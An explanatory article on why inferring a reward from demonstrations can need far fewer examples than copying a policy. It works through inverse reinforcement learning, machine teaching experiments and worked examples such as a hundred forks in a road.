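# Why teaching a reward can take far fewer demonstrations than teaching a policy

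## Learning a policy or a reward from demonstrations

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, is machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone who does it well. People use it when they can do a task but cannot write down exactly what makes a performance good. Driving is the usual example. A highway driver weighs following distance against speed, keeps away from the curb and pedestrians, may slightly prefer the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list these aims and write that, although they drive competently, they could not confidently say how much each should count.

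A program can copy the driver by learning which action to take in each situation, or it can infer what the driver is trying to achieve and work out how to achieve it. Researchers have long argued that inferring the aim should take far fewer recordings, because a short statement of the aim also determines what to do in situations nobody recorded.

### The task as a decision process

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines this as having five parts: states, actions, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. Abbeel and Ng's simulated highway illustrates each part.

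A state describes everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. Here, that is the position of the program's own car and of the cars around it. An action is a choice available in a state. The simulator has five actions. Three steer the car into the left, middle or right lane, and two take it off the road on the left or right. The car travels at a fixed 25 meters a second, faster than the rest of the traffic, so leaving the road is sometimes the only way around another car. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means.

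A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, including traffic patterns that the demonstrator never met. A reward function is a rule that scores states or actions. It contains no instructions. To get from scores to actions, one adds up the scores that a policy π can expect to collect, with later scores counting for less:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

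Here s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states the car passes through, E is the average over chance, and γ is the discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a score ten seconds away counts about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) as much as the same score now. A policy is optimal if it earns the highest expected total. A planner is any procedure that computes a good policy from a reward and the dynamics. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, is one kind of planner.

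The reward function commonly takes a linear form:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The vector φ(s) lists k measured properties of the state, called features, and w lists the k weights that multiply them. Abbeel and Ng used 15 features on the highway. Five indicate which lane the car is in or which side of the road it has driven off, and ten indicate the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, where zero means a collision. From two minutes of polite driving, their program learned weights of 0.0318 for the right lane, −0.0767 for a collision and −0.0035 for driving off the road on the right. By these three weights alone, a moment in the right lane scores 0.0318, a collision there −0.0449, and a moment off the road on the right −0.0035. A planner that has these weights and the dynamics will tend to keep right and will leave the road to avoid a crash, even if the demonstration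 never included a similar blocked lane.

### Copying actions and inferring rewards

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) names two main approaches to imitation learning, behavioral cloning and inverse reinforcement learning. Both start from recorded demonstrations, but they differ in almost everything else.

Behavioral cloning uses supervised learning on pairs of a state and the action the demonstrator chose there. It fits a policy that predicts the action from the state, much as an image classifier predicts a label from a picture. The method uses no reward, dynamics or planner, so what the car does in a state missing from the recordings depends on the policy class, the set of policies the learner considers. With a lookup table, the recordings leave the action in an unvisited state completely open, while a neural network will extrapolate from states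 it represents as similar. Pomerleau's ALVINN (1989), a neural network for an autonomous land vehicle, is among the early attempts at direct mimicry that Abbeel and Ng cite. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent shift in robotics toward models that map sensor readings straight to actions, with no separate planning step.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that explains given behavior, the reverse of reinforcement learning, which starts from the reward. The learner needs the demonstrations, a set of candidate rewards (in the linear case, a list of features) and, in the classical setting, the dynamics. A planner then turns the learned reward into a policy for every state.

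Abbeel and Ng's version is a loop. For a linear reward, the value V(π) equals w·μ(π), where μ(π) holds the discounted total of each feature that the policy can expect to run up: so much time in the right lane, so many collisions. The program estimates these totals for the demonstrator from the recordings and computes them for some arbitrary first policy. Then it repeats the following steps:

1. Find the weights, within a fixed size limit, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
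2. If that margin is at most a small number ε, stop.
3. Otherwise plan an optimal policy for those weights, compute its feature totals, add it to the collection and go back to step 1.

When the loop stops, the demonstrator no longer beats all the collected policies by more than ε under any permitted weights. The true weights are among those permitted, so at least one collected policy comes within ε of the demonstrator under the true weights (leaving aside the error in estimating the demonstrator's totals). The program may not have found the true weights, and Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee depends on matching feature totals, not on recovering the reward. On the highway they ran 30 rounds and picked a policy by inspection.

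This loop's features describe states, so it needs only the sequence of states and not the record of the driver's actions that behavioral cloning requires. However, it has to call a planner in every round, which cloning never does.

### What counts as one demonstration

"Demonstration" can mean a single state and the action taken there, or a whole trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Abbeel and Ng's simulator ran at ten steps a second, and they recorded one two-minute trajectory for each driving style, which makes 1,200 samples. If someone reports that learning a reward took one demonstration and learning a policy took 1,200, both may have used the same two minutes of driving. The 1,200 state-action pairs from one drive are also less informative than 1,200 pairs from separate drives, since the traffic rarely changes much in a tenth of a second.

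The number of demonstrations needed also depends on who chooses them. A teacher who knows the right weights can choose a moment that reveals them, such as when every lane is blocked and the driver moves to the side of the road. A set of demonstrations chosen this way is a teaching set. Random demonstrations show whatever the driver happened to meet, and two quiet minutes may contain no such moment. A teacher can choose informative examples for a cloner too. If a comparison gives the reward learner a teaching set and the cloner a random drive, it attributes the benefit of the teacher's choices to learning a reward.

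Sample complexity is the number of random demonstrations that is enough to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence, such as coming within ε of the demonstrator's value with probability 95%. Arora and Doshi argue for measuring accuracy as the gap in value, under the true reward, between the demonstrator's policy and the learned one. Counting the states where the two policies disagree can mislead, because one wrong action at a crucial point may ruin the task, and two different policies can both be optimal.

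Abbeel and Ng compared learning a reward with copying a policy, giving each method the same number of demonstrations. They used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square blocks, gave each block its own feature, and put positive rewards on a few blocks at random. The learners received from one to about 100,000 random trajectories from an optimal demonstrator. The simplest copier repeated the demonstrator's action in any cell it had seen and moved at random elsewhere. Two others learned one rule for choosing actions in each block. The reward learner came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few trajectories, far fewer than the others needed. The block-by-block copiers beat the simple copier at first but never reached the demonstrator's level, because no policy with a single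 rule per block could match it.

This saving in trajectories is real, but the conditions favored the reward learner. It had the exact dynamics and an exact planner, and its 64 features could express the true reward perfectly. When Abbeel and Ng also told it which blocks carried any reward, it needed even fewer trajectories. The simple copier did not generalize. Counting demonstrations fairly does not equalize the learners' other knowledge, and much of the dispute over the saving is about that knowledge.

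### Where the claim comes from

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998 in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Arora and Doshi credit that paper with the point that a reward transfers better than a policy. Even a slight change in the environment, such as a different level of noise in the dynamics, can make a learned policy unusable, and there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward still applies, so the learner can use it to plan a new policy.

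*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), as quoted in The Gradient's introductory article *Learning from humans* (2018), calls the reward function, in contrast to the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Abbeel and Ng (2004) use the same words, but contrast the reward function with the value function (the expected total reward from each state) as well as the policy. They describe the statement as a presupposition on which reinforcement learning rests. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) still present it as a presupposition, but omit the word "robust".

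The claim began as an assumption about tasks, and nobody presented it as a theorem about data. "Succinct" means that the reward is short to write down, and "transferable" means that it stays useful when the surroundings change. Neither property determines how many demonstrations a learner needs. Ng and Russell were interested in more than teaching, and also wanted to find out what reward a natural system is optimizing. Two of their three algorithms take the demonstrator's entire policy as given, so the learner already knows what to do everywhere and there are no demonstrations to save. The number of demonstrations matters only for the third algorithm, which works from a finite set of trajectories.

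Going from a short description of the reward to few demonstrations takes a further inference. Abbeel and Ng make it when they attribute their grid result to learning a compact representation of the reward. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) explains more generally that assuming the expert behaves optimally favors some policies over others before any data is seen, which lets IRL extend the expert's behavior to unseen states much more effectively.

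### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the argument compares two sets of possibilities. The reward class is the set of reward functions that the learner considers possible. Each reward in it has one or more optimal policies, and all of these together form the induced policy class. As long as few rewards leave ties between actions, a small reward class gives a small induced policy class, even when the number of conceivable policies is astronomical. Demonstrations then shrink the reward class to the consistent rewards, those under which every demonstrated action is optimal. The learner picks one of them and plans. For this to produce good behavior everywhere from few demonstrations, five things have to hold:

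1. The reward class is small compared with the policy class that a cloner would have to search. On Abbeel and Ng's grid a reward is 64 numbers, whereas a table of actions has 16,384 entries, one for each cell. If the premise fails, singling out the reward takes about as much data as singling out the policy, and there is no saving to explain.

2. Each demonstration rules out rewards in a way that bears on all states. With a linear reward, an optimal action in one state puts a constraint on the weights, and the same weights score every other state. If the premise fails, a demonstration teaches the learner about the place where it happened and little else, as with a lookup table.

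3. The learner can plan, and has the correct dynamics to plan with. If it cannot, even the true reward gives a poor policy or none at all.

4. The consistent rewards that remain lead to equally good behavior. Several always remain (a reward of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal), and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that their optimal policies may differ only in states that nobody demonstrated. If the premise fails, the learner can explain every recording and still act badly elsewhere.

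5. The true reward lies in the reward class, and the demonstrator chooses actions in the way the learner assumes. The failure of this premise is misspecification, and it means that more demonstrations can make the learner surer of a wrong reward.

Behavioral cloning does not need a reward class, a planner or knowledge of the dynamics. But its policy class must contain a good policy, a requirement that parallels the fifth premise. The block-by-block copiers on the grid fell short because their policy class did not contain one.

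## How a few demonstrations can settle behavior in every state

The first two premises are that the reward class is small and that one demonstration gives information about how to act in every state. Both are easiest to check in a task with a single unknown number.

### One hundred forks

A traveler meets 100 forks in a road, numbered d = 1 to 100. At each fork, one branch crosses a patch of mud, with a penalty of m, and the other goes around it, which takes d extra steps with a penalty of 1 each. The branches then rejoin, so one choice has no effect on the next. For this traveler, m is 30.5, so the detour is better exactly when d is at most 30.

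A reward learner is given all of this except m. At fork 30 the traveler takes the detour, so the mud is at least as bad as 30 steps, and m is at least 30. At fork 31 the traveler crosses the mud, so m is at most 31. For any m between these limits, the traveler should take the detour at forks 1 to 30 and cross the mud at forks 31 to 100. (If m were exactly 30 or 31, the two branches would be equally good at one fork.) Two demonstrations, each a single state and action, are therefore enough to determine the right action at all 100 forks, even though they don't determine whether m is 30.2 or 30.9.

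A learner that stores one action per fork needs 100 demonstrations. After 99, it has no entry for the last fork, and the other entries don't help it choose an action there.

The two learners start with very different numbers of possibilities. Whatever the value of m, the optimal policy is to take the detour up to some fork k and the mud from then on, where k is anything from 0 to 100. That makes 101 policies, and picking out one of them takes log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The table learner allows every combination of 100 two-way choices. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of those, so picking one out takes 100 bits. (A policy learner told in advance that the rule is a threshold would also start with 101 policies and need only the two demonstrations.)

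*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) explains how two actions, each a choice between two branches, can convey 6.7 bits. When a learner picks the question, it does not know which way the answer will go, so a yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit on average. A learner that chose its own forks would therefore need up to seven, halving the remaining range each time. A teacher who knows m can do better. Suppose the learner considers all 101 policies equally likely. The detour at fork 30 eliminates the 30 policies with k below 30, which conveys only about half a bit. Of the 71 policies that remain, just one has the traveler crossing the mud at fork 31. The learner therefore gives that action a probability of 1 in 71, and seeing it conveys log₂ 71 ≈ 6.1 bits.

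### The same forks, drawn at random

Suppose instead that the learners see 20 demonstrations, each at a fork drawn at random from all 100, with repeats allowed. All 20 draws miss a given fork with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818, so the table learner still has no demonstration for about 82 forks.

The reward learner can decide fork 25 as soon as any draw falls on forks 25 to 30, because a traveler who walks 28 extra steps to avoid the mud would also walk 25. Count forks outward from the threshold, so that fork 30 is the first on its side, fork 29 the second, and so on. The j-th fork on either side stays undecided only if every draw misses a run of j forks, which has probability (1 − j/100)²⁰. With 30 forks on one side and 70 on the other, the expected number of undecided forks is

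Σⱼ₌₁³⁰ (1 − j/100)²⁰ + Σⱼ₌₁⁷⁰ (1 − j/100)²⁰ ≈ 4.28 + 4.28 ≈ 8.6

or about 9. An undecided fork is not necessarily a wrong one. If the table learner tosses a coin at every unseen fork, it gets about 41 of the 100 wrong. If the reward learner assumes that m lies in the middle of the remaining range, it gets two or three wrong.

| Random demonstrations | Forks the reward learner cannot decide | Forks the table learner has not seen |
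|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 95 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 82 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 37 |

How many fewer demonstrations the reward learner needs depends on how the comparison is set up. If a teacher chooses the demonstrations, the reward learner needs 2 and the table learner needs 100, a factor of 50. If the demonstrations are drawn at random, the table learner needs about 245 to have as few unsettled forks as the reward learner has after 20, a factor of 12. If both must settle every fork with certainty, the factor falls to about 3.5, because the reward learner needs 150 random draws on average to see both forks 30 and 31, while the table learner needs about 519 to see all 100 forks.

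The forks are a version of a standard example in machine teaching, the study of how someone who already knows the answer should choose training examples for a learner. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) considers a threshold between 0 and 1. To locate it to within 0.001, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples, or around 10 if it picks them itself. A teacher needs only two, one just on either side of the threshold, and two would still be enough for much finer accuracy. The number of random examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error allowed (*Interactive Machine Learning*, 2025). The learner searches the same set of thresholds in all three cases, so the whole drop from 1,000 to 2 comes from the choice of examples.

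*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) uses a similar trade-off, but has a robot demonstrate and a person infer its reward. The delivery robot loses 3 points for going through mud and 1 point for each action. It first takes two extra actions to avoid mud, so the person can infer that the mud penalty is at least twice the action penalty. Then it goes straight through mud where the way around would take four extra actions, so the person can infer that the mud penalty is at most four times the action penalty. These demonstrations bound the ratio between two reward weights, and the same reasoning works for any number of weights.

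### What an optimal action implies about the weights

Suppose a demonstrator takes action a in state s, and let b be any other action available there.

1. The demonstrator acts optimally, so the expected total score after a is at least as high as after b, assuming optimal behavior from then on. Researchers write these totals as Q\*(s, a) and Q\*(s, b), so Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, b).

2. The reward is linear, R(s) = w·φ(s). The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum. That gives Q\*(s, a) = w·μ(s, a), where μ(s, a) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ] is the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent starts in s, takes a, and then follows the optimal policy.

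3. Substituting this on both sides and rearranging gives

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

This inequality appears in Cakmak and Lopes (2012), *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, and in Brown and Niekum (2019), *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The weights that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, a region called a half-space. One state-action pair gives an inequality for each alternative action, so three if there are four actions. A trajectory gives a set of inequalities for each state it visits. The weights that satisfy all of them form a cone, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes no decision. If the demonstrator shows the optimal actions in every state, the cone contains exactly the weights under which the whole policy is optimal. Ng and Russell had already characterized this set in *Algorithms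 for inverse reinforcement learning*.

The learner has to work out the feature totals μ from the dynamics and from what the demonstrator would do after b, because the recordings don't include them.

Several IRL methods satisfy the inequality if they assume that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Brown and Niekum prove that Bayesian IRL, which gives each candidate reward a probability based on the demonstrations, assigns zero probability to any reward that violates the inequality. They extend the result to policy matching using a proof from Melo, Lopes and Ferreira (2010), *Analysis of inverse reinforcement learning with perturbed demonstrations*, that the two methods have the same solutions.

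When feedback is scarce, a learner gets more from a demonstration than from most other kinds of feedback, because each demonstration supplies many inequalities at once. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested each kind separately by giving a learner five pieces of it on a small grid. Demonstrations left the smallest set of possible weights. Comparisons, in which a person says which of two trajectories is better, left a larger set because each supplies only one inequality. With unlimited feedback the order reversed, because comparisons can also rank bad trajectories against each other, which an optimal demonstrator never does.

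### Why the inequality applies in states nobody demonstrated

In the fork example, let the two features be the number of mud crossings and the number of extra steps, and suppose the learner no longer knows the cost of a step, c, either. Then w = (−m, −c). At fork 30, the detour has feature totals (0, 30) and the mud has (1, 0), so the traveler's choice of the detour gives w·(−1, 30) ≥ 0, or m ≥ 30c. The choice to cross the mud at fork 31 gives w·(1, −31) ≥ 0, or m ≤ 31c. Adding the two inequalities gives c ≥ 0, so the learner also finds out that the traveler does not enjoy extra steps.

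Now take fork 20, which nobody has demonstrated. The detour is right there if w·(−1, 20) ≥ 0. But

(−1, 20) = 11 × (−1, 30) + 10 × (1, −31)

Every consistent w gives both vectors on the right a score of zero or more, so it must also give the vector on the left a score of zero or more. The learner can therefore know which way to go at fork 20 without seeing a demonstration there, and similar sums settle the other 97 forks.

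In general, the demonstrations settle a choice between two actions if the difference in their feature totals is a sum of demonstrated differences, each multiplied by a non-negative number. Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, shows that these are the only choices they settle. If one of the forks had ice instead of mud, no combination of differences in mud and steps would produce a difference in ice, so the choice there would stay open however many muddy forks the learner had seen. The saving therefore depends on the same trade-offs recurring in many states.

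Demonstrations also carry information about places the demonstrator avoided. Because μ(s, b) totals the features along the route not taken, a demonstrator who walks around something shows how bad it is without touching it.

### Two starts on a six-state grid

Brown and Niekum illustrate this on a grid with two rows and three columns. The top left cell is the goal, where the task ends. The top middle cell is grey and the others are white. A white cell scores w₀, the grey cell scores w₁, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and if it moves into the outer wall it stays where it is. The demonstrator dislikes the grey cell so much that from the top right corner it goes down, left, left and up to reach the goal, instead of taking the two-move route through the grey cell.

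A demonstration from that corner sets the two routes directly against each other. With the long route on the left and the short one on the right, its optimality means that

w₀ + γw₀ + γ²w₀ + γ³w₀ + γ⁴w₀ ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀

Canceling the shared terms and dividing by γ gives w₁ ≤ (1 + γ² + γ³)w₀ = 2.539w₀. The demonstrator also ended the task when it could have moved among white cells forever, so w₀ ≤ 0. Time in a white cell therefore carries a penalty, and the grey cell's penalty is at least 2.539 times as large. Seeing the optimal action in every state would give a learner only these two inequalities, so this one trajectory contains all the information the policy provides about the weights.

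A demonstration that starts in the bottom middle cell reveals much less. The goal is two moves away through either the white corner cell or the grey cell. By choosing white, the demonstrator shows only that w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ w₀, the constraints Brown and Niekum give for their example of a less informative demonstration. Grey may be no worse than white. A learner could settle on w₀ = −1 and w₁ = −2, which fits the demonstration perfectly. But from the top right corner it would go through the grey cell, because the penalty for the shortcut is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while the penalty for the three white cells it replaces is 0.9 + 0.729 + 0.656 ≈ 2.29.

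The pair (w₀, w₁) can be drawn as a direction on a circle. Demonstrating from the less informative start leaves a 45-degree arc of possible directions, and demonstrating from the better start leaves a 21.5-degree arc. Neither comes close to identifying the true weights, but every direction in the smaller arc leads to the same policy on this grid, while directions in the larger arc lead to two policies that disagree in the top right corner.

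### Tests on larger grids

Brown and Niekum then tested demonstrations chosen by a teaching program on 20 random grids of 9 by 9 cells. Each cell had one of eight features, and each demonstration was a single state-action pair. The program knew the true reward weights. It listed the inequalities that define the demonstrator's policy, dropped those that followed from the others, and picked pairs until they covered the rest. A separate IRL learner received the pairs, inferred a reward and planned with it. Brown and Niekum repeated the test with pairs drawn at random, with the redundant inequalities left in, and with the earlier selection method of Cakmak and Lopes.

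| How the pairs were chosen | Average number of pairs | Wrong actions | Loss in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| To cover every inequality that matters | 17.16 | 0.667% | 0.001 |
| To cover redundant inequalities too | 66.74 | 0.617% | 0.001 |
| At random | 17.70 | 10.123% | 0.015 |
| By volume (Cakmak and Lopes), at its best | 8.45 | 18.642% | 0.555 |

With 17.16 well-chosen pairs, the learner got about one cell wrong for every two grids. A learner that stored one action for each of a grid's 81 cells would need 81 pairs, nearly five times as many. This comparison is only arithmetic, because Brown and Niekum did not run a behavioral cloning baseline. A cloner that generalized from one cell to another might have needed fewer than 81 pairs, but it would not have had the feature map and exact dynamics that the reward learner used.

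A factor of five is much smaller than the factor of fifty for the forks. Eight weights allow many more trade-offs than a single penalty, and the teacher can only use those that occur on the map. On smaller grids of 6 by 6 cells, Brown and Niekum found that the number of chosen demonstrations rose with the number of features. An ordinary set of demonstrations can also be very repetitive. In the second row of the table, nearly 50 extra pairs made almost no difference because they only repeated what the first 17 or so already implied.

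### Stopping too early

The last row shows that the smallest number is not always the best. Cakmak and Lopes measure a learner's remaining uncertainty by the volume of weights still possible. They estimate it by sampling weight vectors at random and counting those that satisfy all the inequalities. Their method adds whichever demonstration shrinks this volume the most. In Brown and Niekum's test, it stopped when no further demonstration reduced the estimate. With ten million samples, it stopped after 8.45 pairs on average, and the learner then chose wrong actions in 18.6% of cells. With ten thousand samples, it stopped after 3.85 pairs on average, and the learner chose wrong actions in 44.1% of cells.

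Brown and Niekum attribute this to estimating volumes by random sampling, which becomes unreliable when there are many weights. On 6 by 6 grids with ten or more features, the method still picked too few demonstrations when the demonstrator always took the same action in a given state.

Ties between actions add to the problem. If two actions are equally good in some state and the learner sees both, it learns that each is at least as good as the other, and the two inequalities combine into an equation. This is harmless in the fork example, where seeing both branches at fork 30 would show that m is exactly 30. But with eight weights, one equation still leaves seven dimensions open. A seven-dimensional slice of an eight-dimensional space has zero volume, like a sheet with no thickness, so the method calculates that no uncertainty remains. On one small grid, it stopped without any evidence about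 how two of the cell colors compared.

Any reward learner can fail in this way if it has too little data. A learner trained only on the detour at fork 30 could infer that m is at least 30, but not what to do at forks 31 to 100. It could choose m = 1,000, which fits that demonstration, and be wrong at 70 forks.

### Who chooses the demonstrations

Random pairs did surprisingly well on the 9 by 9 grids. Brown and Niekum drew 20 for each grid, which left an average of 17.7, presumably because some draws repeated. From these, the learner chose correctly in about 90% of cells. A lookup table with 17.7 entries would have had no entry for 78% of them, so the reward learner generalized a good deal even without a teacher. Still, it made about 15 times as many mistakes as it did with a similar number of chosen pairs. Most of these mistakes must have been minor, given how little value it lost.

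Cakmak and Lopes had measured the same gap by counting demonstrations. They used two maps with three features each and set two tasks on each map. The demonstrator always followed the optimal policy, so only the starting points differed. On the first map, the learner had to find out how dark ground compared with light ground on the way to a single goal. One well-chosen trajectory, starting where the two routes to the goal were almost equally good, was enough for each task. Learners given random starting points needed about 16 times as many trajectories to perform similarly. On the second map, which had two goals, they needed about 8 times as many. Their volume method worked on these small problems, which had only three weights.

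Choosing demonstrations instead of drawing them uniformly can also help the learner in environments it has never seen. Larian and colleagues generated 50 grids of 6 by 6 cells with the same weights but different layouts, and kept 10 for testing. When a program chose both the grids and the demonstrations, the learner's policies lost no value on the 10 unseen grids. With the same amount of feedback drawn uniformly, they clearly lost value.

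A learner that picks its own questions may get part of this benefit. Brown and Niekum compared three strategies for picking questions with random questions and with a teacher's choices, using 100 random 10-by-10 grids. The strategy that asked about states where the learner was least sure of the action ended up no better than random. The best strategy, which asked about states where a mistake might lose the most reward, came close to the teacher's choices.

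A learner can also gain from treating its demonstrations as teaching. Brown and Niekum built one that favors rewards under which the demonstrations are informative as well as optimal, on the assumption that a teacher conveying a different reward would have chosen different demonstrations. In a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins, it needed fewer of the teacher's demonstrations than an ordinary Bayesian learner. Favoring such rewards is justified only if the teacher chose the demonstrations to be informative.

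People often choose demonstrations poorly, even when they try to choose well. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people online to teach their four tasks to an imaginary robot, with a $4 prize for whoever taught best with the fewest examples. Participants chose only the starting square, and the program drew the optimal route from there. Of the 40 who received no teaching advice, only 5 picked an optimal set of demonstrations, and on the two harder tasks nobody did. Common mistakes were starting very close to the goal and assuming that the longest path was the most informative. The other 40 were told to look for places where the alternatives were also good options, and 17 of them taught optimally.

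## When a reward is simpler than the policy it produces

Whether a reward is simpler than the policy it produces depends on how one measures simplicity and which policies the learner allows. In the example of the hundred forks, the reward needed one number, while the policy needed a hundred entries when written as a table. But the same policy can be written as "take the detour if d is below t", which contains only one number.

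### Three measures that disagree

The easiest way to measure the complexity of a reward or policy is to count its parameters, the numbers that can be adjusted. A second measure is the logarithm of the number of distinct policies in a class, which gave the 6.7 bits at the forks. A third, description length, is the length of the shortest computer program that writes out a particular reward or policy.

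These measures can give very different answers, even for the forks:

| Policies the learner considers | Parameters | Bits to pick out one | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour if d is below t | 1 | 6.7 | Short for every policy |
| One number whose binary digits list the actions | 1 | 100 | About 100 bits for most policies |
| Any table of actions | 100 | 100 | About 100 bits for most, a few words for "always detour" |
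| Two fixed tables, each filled in by tossing coins | 1 | 1 | About 100 bits for each |

In the second row, each demonstration reveals one digit, so the learner needs 100 demonstrations to find its single parameter. In the last row, neither table has a short description, but the learner already has both tables, so one demonstration at a fork where they differ is enough to tell them apart. In both cases the number of demonstrations depends on the size of the class, not on the number of parameters or the description length.

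Parameters matter when they keep the class small, and in linear rules they do. Suppose the sign of a weighted sum of k features decides between two branches at each of n forks. A standard counting result limits the number of policies to

2 × [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, k−1) ]

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For 100 forks and three weights, this comes to 9,902 policies, or 13.3 bits. Eight weights allow about 35 bits, still far below the 100 bits of the unrestricted table.

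### The policies that a reward class induces

If each reward has just one optimal policy, a class of N rewards induces at most N policies, and possibly far fewer. For example, a thousand values of m between 0 and 101 induce at most 101 policies at the forks. The limit of N may not hold when equally good actions tie, because one reward can then have several optimal policies.

Suppose a policy learner has the list of induced policies before it sees any demonstrations. After each demonstration, it crosses out the policies that would have acted differently. The policies left are exactly those that are optimal for some reward still consistent with the demonstrations. The policy learner therefore always has the same policies to choose from as the reward learner, whoever selects the demonstrations, so it never needs more demonstrations than the reward learner does.

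At the forks, the list amounts to the rule "detour if d is below t". A learner that knows this form of rule but not t needs the same two demonstrations from a teacher as the reward learner, and has just as few undecided forks after any number of random demonstrations. So the saving comes from restricting which policies the learner considers, and a reward class is one way to state that restriction.

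Learning a reward instead of a policy doesn't reduce the number of demonstrations needed if the learner allows every possible reward on state-action pairs. For any policy that assigns one action to each state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others makes that policy the only optimal one. The learner therefore allows every such policy, and has as much left to find out as one that learns a table listing the action for each state.

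Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the induced policy class in this way and measure its size by the number of distinct optimal policies it contains. The part of their error bound that comes from limited data grows with the logarithm of that number. They also found that IRL often works better when it plans with a shorter horizon than the demonstrator's, especially if demonstrations are scarce. They attribute this to a shorter horizon inducing a smaller class, which leaves less room for overfitting. A shorter horizon can shrink the class only if something already limits the rewards, since the 1-and-0 construction works at any horizon.

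Counting one policy per reward also assumes that the learner knows the dynamics. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) construct a family of two-step tasks that share one reward, which the learner knows exactly. Since the reward class has only one member, identifying the reward takes zero bits. But the tasks differ in where actions lead, and a learner needs a number of rounds proportional to the number of states divided by ε to come within ε of the demonstrator's score. This holds even if the learner can try actions itself and ask the demonstrator what to do along the way. The learner can tell from the reward which states are good, but not which actions lead to them, so one reward can induce as many policies as there are possible dynamics.

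### Why people state the restriction as a reward

If a list of policies works as well as a reward class, a designer could write the list instead. This is easy at the forks but impractical on Abbeel and Ng's grid. Even if each of the grid's 64 blocks carried either a fixed reward or none, there would be 2⁶⁴ possible rewards, or about 18 quintillion, each with its own table of 16,384 actions. Writing down the 64 features takes only a few lines, and a planner can compute the policy for any one reward when the learner needs it. A designer who guesses at a restriction on policies may also exclude the right one, as happened with the copiers that learned one rule per block.

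Theorists have found tasks where the reward is much simpler than the optimal policy. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds tasks from 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that they satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves three variables. A proposed solution is easy to check but may be very hard to find. In these tasks, a circuit with a small fixed number of layers can compute the dynamics and the reward, but computing the optimal policy is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a related gap for nearly all members of a broader family of tasks. The dynamics and the reward are again simple, but no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can compute the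 expected total score of each action at the first step.

These results are about computation. "Plan for this reward with these dynamics" completely describes the optimal policy, so the policy's description is never longer than the reward, the dynamics and the planner put together. It becomes long only if the policy has to produce its actions quickly, without planning, as a cloner's neural network does. The cloner may then need a huge policy class to include a good policy, and a larger class generally takes more demonstrations. The reward learner avoids this by leaving the hard computation to the planner, which has to solve an NP-complete problem in the 3-SAT tasks.

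Copying can also be harder because demonstrators do things that have no effect on the score. Viano and colleagues construct tasks in which each observation mixes a few relevant facts with a great deal of irrelevant detail, and the demonstrator's actions may depend on the detail. Any policy class that covers all these demonstrators has to be exponentially large. A class with two dimensions is enough to represent the expected total score after each action, which is all that a learner needs to perform equally well. (Their method for learning from such a class has to question the demonstrator as it goes, and they prove that recordings alone are not enough.)

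*Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) tests a milder version on a random task with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only seven features. One demonstrator used a policy with seven parameters, and another used a three-layer neural network. Behavioral cloning struggled to copy the network and did much worse than a learner that estimated action scores. The task was equally simple with either demonstrator, so a demonstrator can be hard to copy even when the task is simple.

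### When the policy is simpler

The fork example can also be changed so that the cloner needs fewer demonstrations than the reward learner. Suppose each of the 100 forks has a different obstacle with its own penalty, and every penalty happens to exceed 100. The reward now contains 100 unrelated numbers, while the optimal policy is always to take the detour. A reward learner that treats the penalties as unrelated is equivalent to a table with a separate entry for each fork, so it can be trained on 99 detours and still be unable to determine what to do at the last fork. A cloner that considers only two policies, "always detour" and "never detour", needs one demonstration, because that restriction lets it generalize from one fork to all the others.

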